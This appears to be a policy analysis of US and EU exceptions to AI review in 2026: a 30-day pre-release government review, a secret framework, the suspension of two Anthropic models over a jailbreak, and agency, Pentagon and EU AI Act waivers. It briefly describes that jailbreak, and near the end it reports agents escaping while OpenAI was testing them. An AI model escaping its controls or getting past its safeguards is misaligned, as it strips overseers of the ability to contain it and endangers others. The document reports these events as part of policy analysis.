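The order counts the 30 days back from the planned release to those partners, though news reports usually described them as 30 days before public release. A company that gave the government the full 30 days and the partners another two weeks would have to start about six weeks before its public launch. The 30 days are a maximum, so a three-day review would also comply with the order.

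An earlier draft reportedly allowed up to 90 days, or about 64 business days. A 30-day window has about 21 business days, just above the 20 that the European Commission's code treats as appropriate for most tests. That could be long enough for a well-staffed team that has its tests ready, but it leaves little time to investigate a surprising result.

Trump had been due to sign a broader version of the executive order on 21 May. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, writes that he postponed the signing because he disliked "certain aspects" of the order, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. According to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), he was reportedly worried that the order would hold American companies back in their competition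 with Chinese models.

These reports link Sacks and the industry to the delay, but they don't establish who proposed 30 days. In BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Sean Cooksey, a lobbyist and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the cut "a minor win" for the industry. He thought the rest of the order was much the same as before, including parts that companies had complained about.

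### A framework that companies have to remember

The White House finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August but decided not to publish it. An official told Axios that the administration was under no obligation to "broadcast" everything unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Officials did not let anyone photograph the final text when they presented it to companies, so the companies have been working largely from memory.

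People briefed on the text described parts of it to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on 4 August. The text covers closed models, whose developers don't release the weights, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, the government must store the model in a secure environment, limit which employees can use it and log their access. Officials also encouraged companies to submit near-final versions, which should give more reliable results than the unfinished checkpoints that OpenAI's testers had complained about.

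Nothing reported about the framework covers shorter or partial reviews, so it is unclear whether a modest update to a covered model needs the full 30 days, or whether officials can drop some tests when a company is in a hurry. De Mooy (2026) notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that nobody has defined when the period starts, what justifies an extension or what happens when it runs out. She wants the model to go ahead by default when the period ends unless the government invokes a specific legal power. This would stop officials from holding a model indefinitely, but it would also let an overstretched review team approve a dangerous model by doing nothing.

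Leaving out open models, whose weights anyone can download, exempts them by category. A practical argument for this is that reviewing every open model would burden many small developers. But the case for checking an open model before release would be stronger than for a covered closed model with the same hacking ability. If testers missed something, a company could switch off the closed model, but nobody could recall open weights that thousands of people had copied.

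The secrecy may also reduce the number of companies that take part in the review. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports industry fears that companies left out of the briefings would not volunteer for a process they knew so little about. On 1 September, the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for the framework's text, its legal basis and the list of participating companies. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes the group's complaint that the executive branch is choosing, without oversight from Congress, which companies can release products. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (2026) by Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank.

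### Two Anthropic models withdrawn within hours

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of trusted organisations. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all access by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) states that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

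The department has not published its legal basis. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks it most likely used an "is informed" letter, which lets officials require a company to get an export licence immediately and without public consultation. The government had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Export law applies most clearly to a model's weights, which a company could send abroad. It is much less clear that a foreign customer who queries a model on an American server is receiving an export.

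Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the method was. Sacks said that it could make a cyber weapon work, and that the administration acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the method as asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it, which had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities.

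Anthropic later tested older and weaker models on the same tasks. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could write the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report. If that is right, the shutdown did little to protect anyone, because an attacker could have used another public model. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, and the government has not published the evidence it acted on.

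The company trained a new filter that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time, but it also refuses harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. The restriction had lasted 18 days, far less than most of the emergency authorizations for Covid tests. Anthropic had a strong incentive to get the restriction removed quickly, while a company with an emergency permit usually gains from keeping the permit.

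This was a stricter standard than any the models had faced before launch. Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards. They found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, and Anthropic released the model expecting that people would find narrow ones. The company argued that if every developer had to recall a model over a single narrow jailbreak, new releases would essentially stop across the industry.

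The government didn't apply the export order to everyone. According to Rozenshtein, it reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking capabilities. Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court at the time over an attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. This doesn't prove that officials acted out of spite, but spite is very hard to rule out when the government acts through an urgent letter without published criteria.

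### GPT-5.6 waits for approval

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 openly. On 26 June it instead gave the model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and told officials who they were. In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, OpenAI objected that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept good tools from the people who needed them, including those defending computer systems. In the same post, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the company described the limited release as a short-term step while it worked with officials on the framework.

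OpenAI released the model widely on 9 July, 13 days after the preview, once it had received what it called a green light from the government. Smillie (2026) reports in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* that Altman had dealt with the commerce and treasury secretaries and praised the government's testing, provided it was "understandable, fair and quick". Altman didn't say what OpenAI had changed. The delay may have produced better safeguards, but outsiders can't tell whether the changes concerned safety.

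A 13-day delay would cost about $93 million for a company that loses $50 million a week, like the firm in the earlier example. OpenAI accepted a wait of that length without a published order, two weeks after Anthropic had lost its best models in an evening. Commercial pressure normally pushes a company to shorten its review, but here the threat of a longer and less predictable shutdown probably gave OpenAI a commercial reason to accept a review.

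### Is this licensing?

Conner argues that American AI companies now need a licence in practice. He calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in the full title of his Lawfare article, and makes the case at length in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The government decides which models are covered, influences who gets them early and has approved the wide release of at least one. He thinks no single step amounts to licensing, but the combination does because every company has seen what happened to Anthropic. In June, Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made a similar argument from the political right, describing the order as creating an involuntary system of approval.

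On paper, a company may decline the review and release its model. Section 3(c) of the order bars reading the section on model review as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". According to an article in Just Security, the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute, and courts would likely block any attempt quickly.

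But the disclaimer applies only to that section of the order, and the Commerce Department acted under export law. So even if the order is voluntary, the government can still punish a company that ignores its wishes. Anthropic's models were already on sale, so the export order is evidence that the government can recall a product. GPT-5.6 is better evidence of licensing, since OpenAI waited for approval before its wide release. A company that refused the review, released a covered model and suffered no consequences would be decisive evidence that the review is voluntary, but no such case is known.

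Conner's argument therefore describes the summer of 2026 better than the reply does, though two cases from the weeks when officials were still writing the framework are not enough to show that the practice will last. Conner accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and wants Congress to provide for this by law, with disclosure and access to the courts. Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe releases if it is based on a statute and a clear, fair process.

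An approval process without written rules can become more lenient as easily as it can become stricter. Conner worries that a president could hold back one company's model and approve a competitor's with little scrutiny, perhaps one in which his family had invested. If officials began approving favoured models after two days, outsiders would have no published standard to compare the decision with. De Mooy mentions reports that the administration told its testing centre, CAISI, to stop publishing its assessments of models. She proposes yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long each review took and how it ended. These would show whether reviews were getting shorter without exposing any secret test.

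### Waivers for the government's own AI

American agencies use AI themselves, for example to check benefit claims or screen travellers. The White House budget office set the rules for this in memorandum M-25-21, from April 2025. They apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators, keep a human in charge, offer people a way to appeal and take account of feedback from users and the public. It must stop using a system that doesn't comply.

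The agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these practices for a particular system. The officer must first assess the risk and then decide in writing that following the rule would make people less safe overall or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work. For example, if an agency uses AI to route emergency calls after a hurricane, a waiver would be sensible because stopping the system for two months of testing might cause more deaths than its errors would. The "unacceptable obstacle" ground is easier to apply too broadly, because almost any manager can describe a delay as an obstacle to important work.

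The chief AI officer must report each waiver to the budget office within 30 days, recheck it every year and publish a summary with the reasons. This is a better record than most AI companies keep. But the same officer is also responsible for speeding up the agency's use of AI, much as Mulloy at NASA was responsible for both the booster project and the waivers. A waiver also has no fixed end date, so an officer can make it a standing exception by confirming it each year.

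An agency can sometimes skip the practices without a waiver. They don't apply to small, time-limited pilots that the chief AI officer has approved, and an agency can conclude that a system on the budget office's list of presumed high-impact uses doesn't meet the definition of high-impact. The memorandum also doesn't cover national security systems.

No government-wide count of waivers under M-25-21 is known, because agencies publish them separately. The most informative figures are for extensions under the Biden administration's earlier memorandum. The government's 2024 inventory listed a few hundred AI uses that affected rights or safety, and roughly 200 of them, more than half, had extensions of up to a year. Most of these systems were running or being built before they had to comply.

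The Trump administration then replaced the memorandum and gave agencies until 3 April 2026. The original deadline had been 1 December 2024, so every agency gained 16 months without having to apply. Some of that time may have been useful, since agencies had to fit their work to new definitions. But a count of only waivers and individual extensions would leave out the extra 16 months.

### Waivers in the Pentagon

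The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, goes much further. Its AI strategy of 9 January 2026 created a board to remove obstacles to the use of AI. The board can waive any internal requirement not set by statute. The obstacles listed in the strategy include testing, certification and the permits that federal computer systems need, called authorizations to operate. Hegseth wrote in the strategy that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment.

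A military argument for waivers is that soldiers may die while a useful system waits for paperwork, that rules written for aircraft software may suit a chatbot poorly, and that a faster opponent could gain an advantage. But the board that grants them exists to remove barriers, so its members will probably look better when they approve a waiver than when they refuse one. By contrast, SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine programme, gave the decision to people who were not responsible for the schedule.

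A 2023 directive already allowed a narrower waiver. It requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field. Only the deputy secretary can waive those reviews, and only for urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the legal review. The 2026 strategy does not require a public list of waivers or an end date for each one, and the Pentagon has published no figures on how often it has used either waiver power.

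### Exceptions in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps decide who gets welfare benefits. Before selling one, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality and human oversight. For most of the uses the Act lists, the provider does this check itself.

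Under Article 46 of the EU AI Act, a national regulator may allow a particular system onto its market before the normal assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life and health. The permission lasts for a limited period while the provider completes the assessment. The regulator has to inform the European Commission and the other member states, and the permission counts as justified if none of them objects within 15 days.

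In urgent cases, police and civil protection authorities may start using a system before they have permission, as long as they request permission without undue delay. If the regulator refuses, they must stop immediately and discard the results, but they can't undo actions they have already taken, such as questioning a suspect.

Article 46 formally keeps the same standard. The regulator must still conclude that the system meets the Act's requirements, but it does so before the assessment that would normally show this is finished. In practice, the regulator will have to rely on whatever evidence the provider has ready.

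Article 6(3) lets providers exempt their own systems from the high-risk rules by classifying them as not high-risk. A system for one of the listed uses qualifies if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does a narrow procedural task or improves work that a person has already finished. A program that removes duplicate job applications could qualify, but one that ranks the applicants could not, because a system that profiles people always counts as high-risk.

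A provider that exempts itself has to write down its reasoning before it sells the system, show it to regulators on request and enter the system in an EU database. The Commission proposed abolishing this registration in 2025, but the European Parliament and the member states kept it. Without the database, nobody could count these exemptions to measure how far they wear down review. Regulators can reclassify a system and fine a provider that mislabelled it to avoid the rules.

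Neither exception has been needed yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI built into products such as machinery from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Supporters of the delay had a good argument, because the technical standards companies were supposed to follow weren't ready. But the delay gives every provider at least another year without having to show that it needs the time.

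Part of this relief could last. A system already on the market when the rules begin has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2030 regardless. A company that launches a hiring tool in 2027 could therefore sell it for years without the conformity assessment that a competitor launching in 2028 needs.

### Comparing the routes

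The table includes the two American powers over private companies' models, although these add review instead of removing it.

| Route | Who decides | Time limit | What the public sees | Work owed afterwards | Record of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early review under the June order | NSA director designates models; no formal power to approve a release | Up to 30 days | Only the order | No public incident reports | No figures |
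| Export-control order | Commerce Department | None stated | The affected company's account | Set case by case | One known order, covering two models |
| M-25-21 waiver | The agency's chief AI officer | None, but a yearly check | A summary of each waiver | Report to the budget office | No known total |
| Pentagon waiver under the 2026 strategy | A board inside the department | None stated | Nothing required | None stated | No figures |
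| Article 46 permission | National regulator | Limited period | No general duty to publish; regulators notify the Commission | Finish the assessment | Rules not yet in force |
| Article 6(3) exemption | The provider | None | An entry in an EU database | Show the reasoning on request | Rules not yet in force |

Only Article 46 requires someone to complete the check that the exception postponed. The Pentagon's waivers are at the other extreme, because no outsider takes part and no one has to revisit the skipped requirement.

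The American review is weak on follow-up too. Axios' *Scoop* (9 September 2026) reported that the framework has no process for companies to publicly report harm their models cause before release, a gap that the attack on Hugging Face had exposed. A 30-day check close to launch would have come too late to prevent that attack, since OpenAI was still testing the models when their agents escaped.

Without these figures, it is impossible to tell whether government exceptions for AI are becoming more common. M-25-21 offers the best chance of finding out soon, because agencies already have to publish their waivers and their inventories of AI systems. A researcher could divide each agency's number of waivers by its number of listed systems each year, but the result would leave out pilots, military systems and anything the agency had decided was not high-impact.
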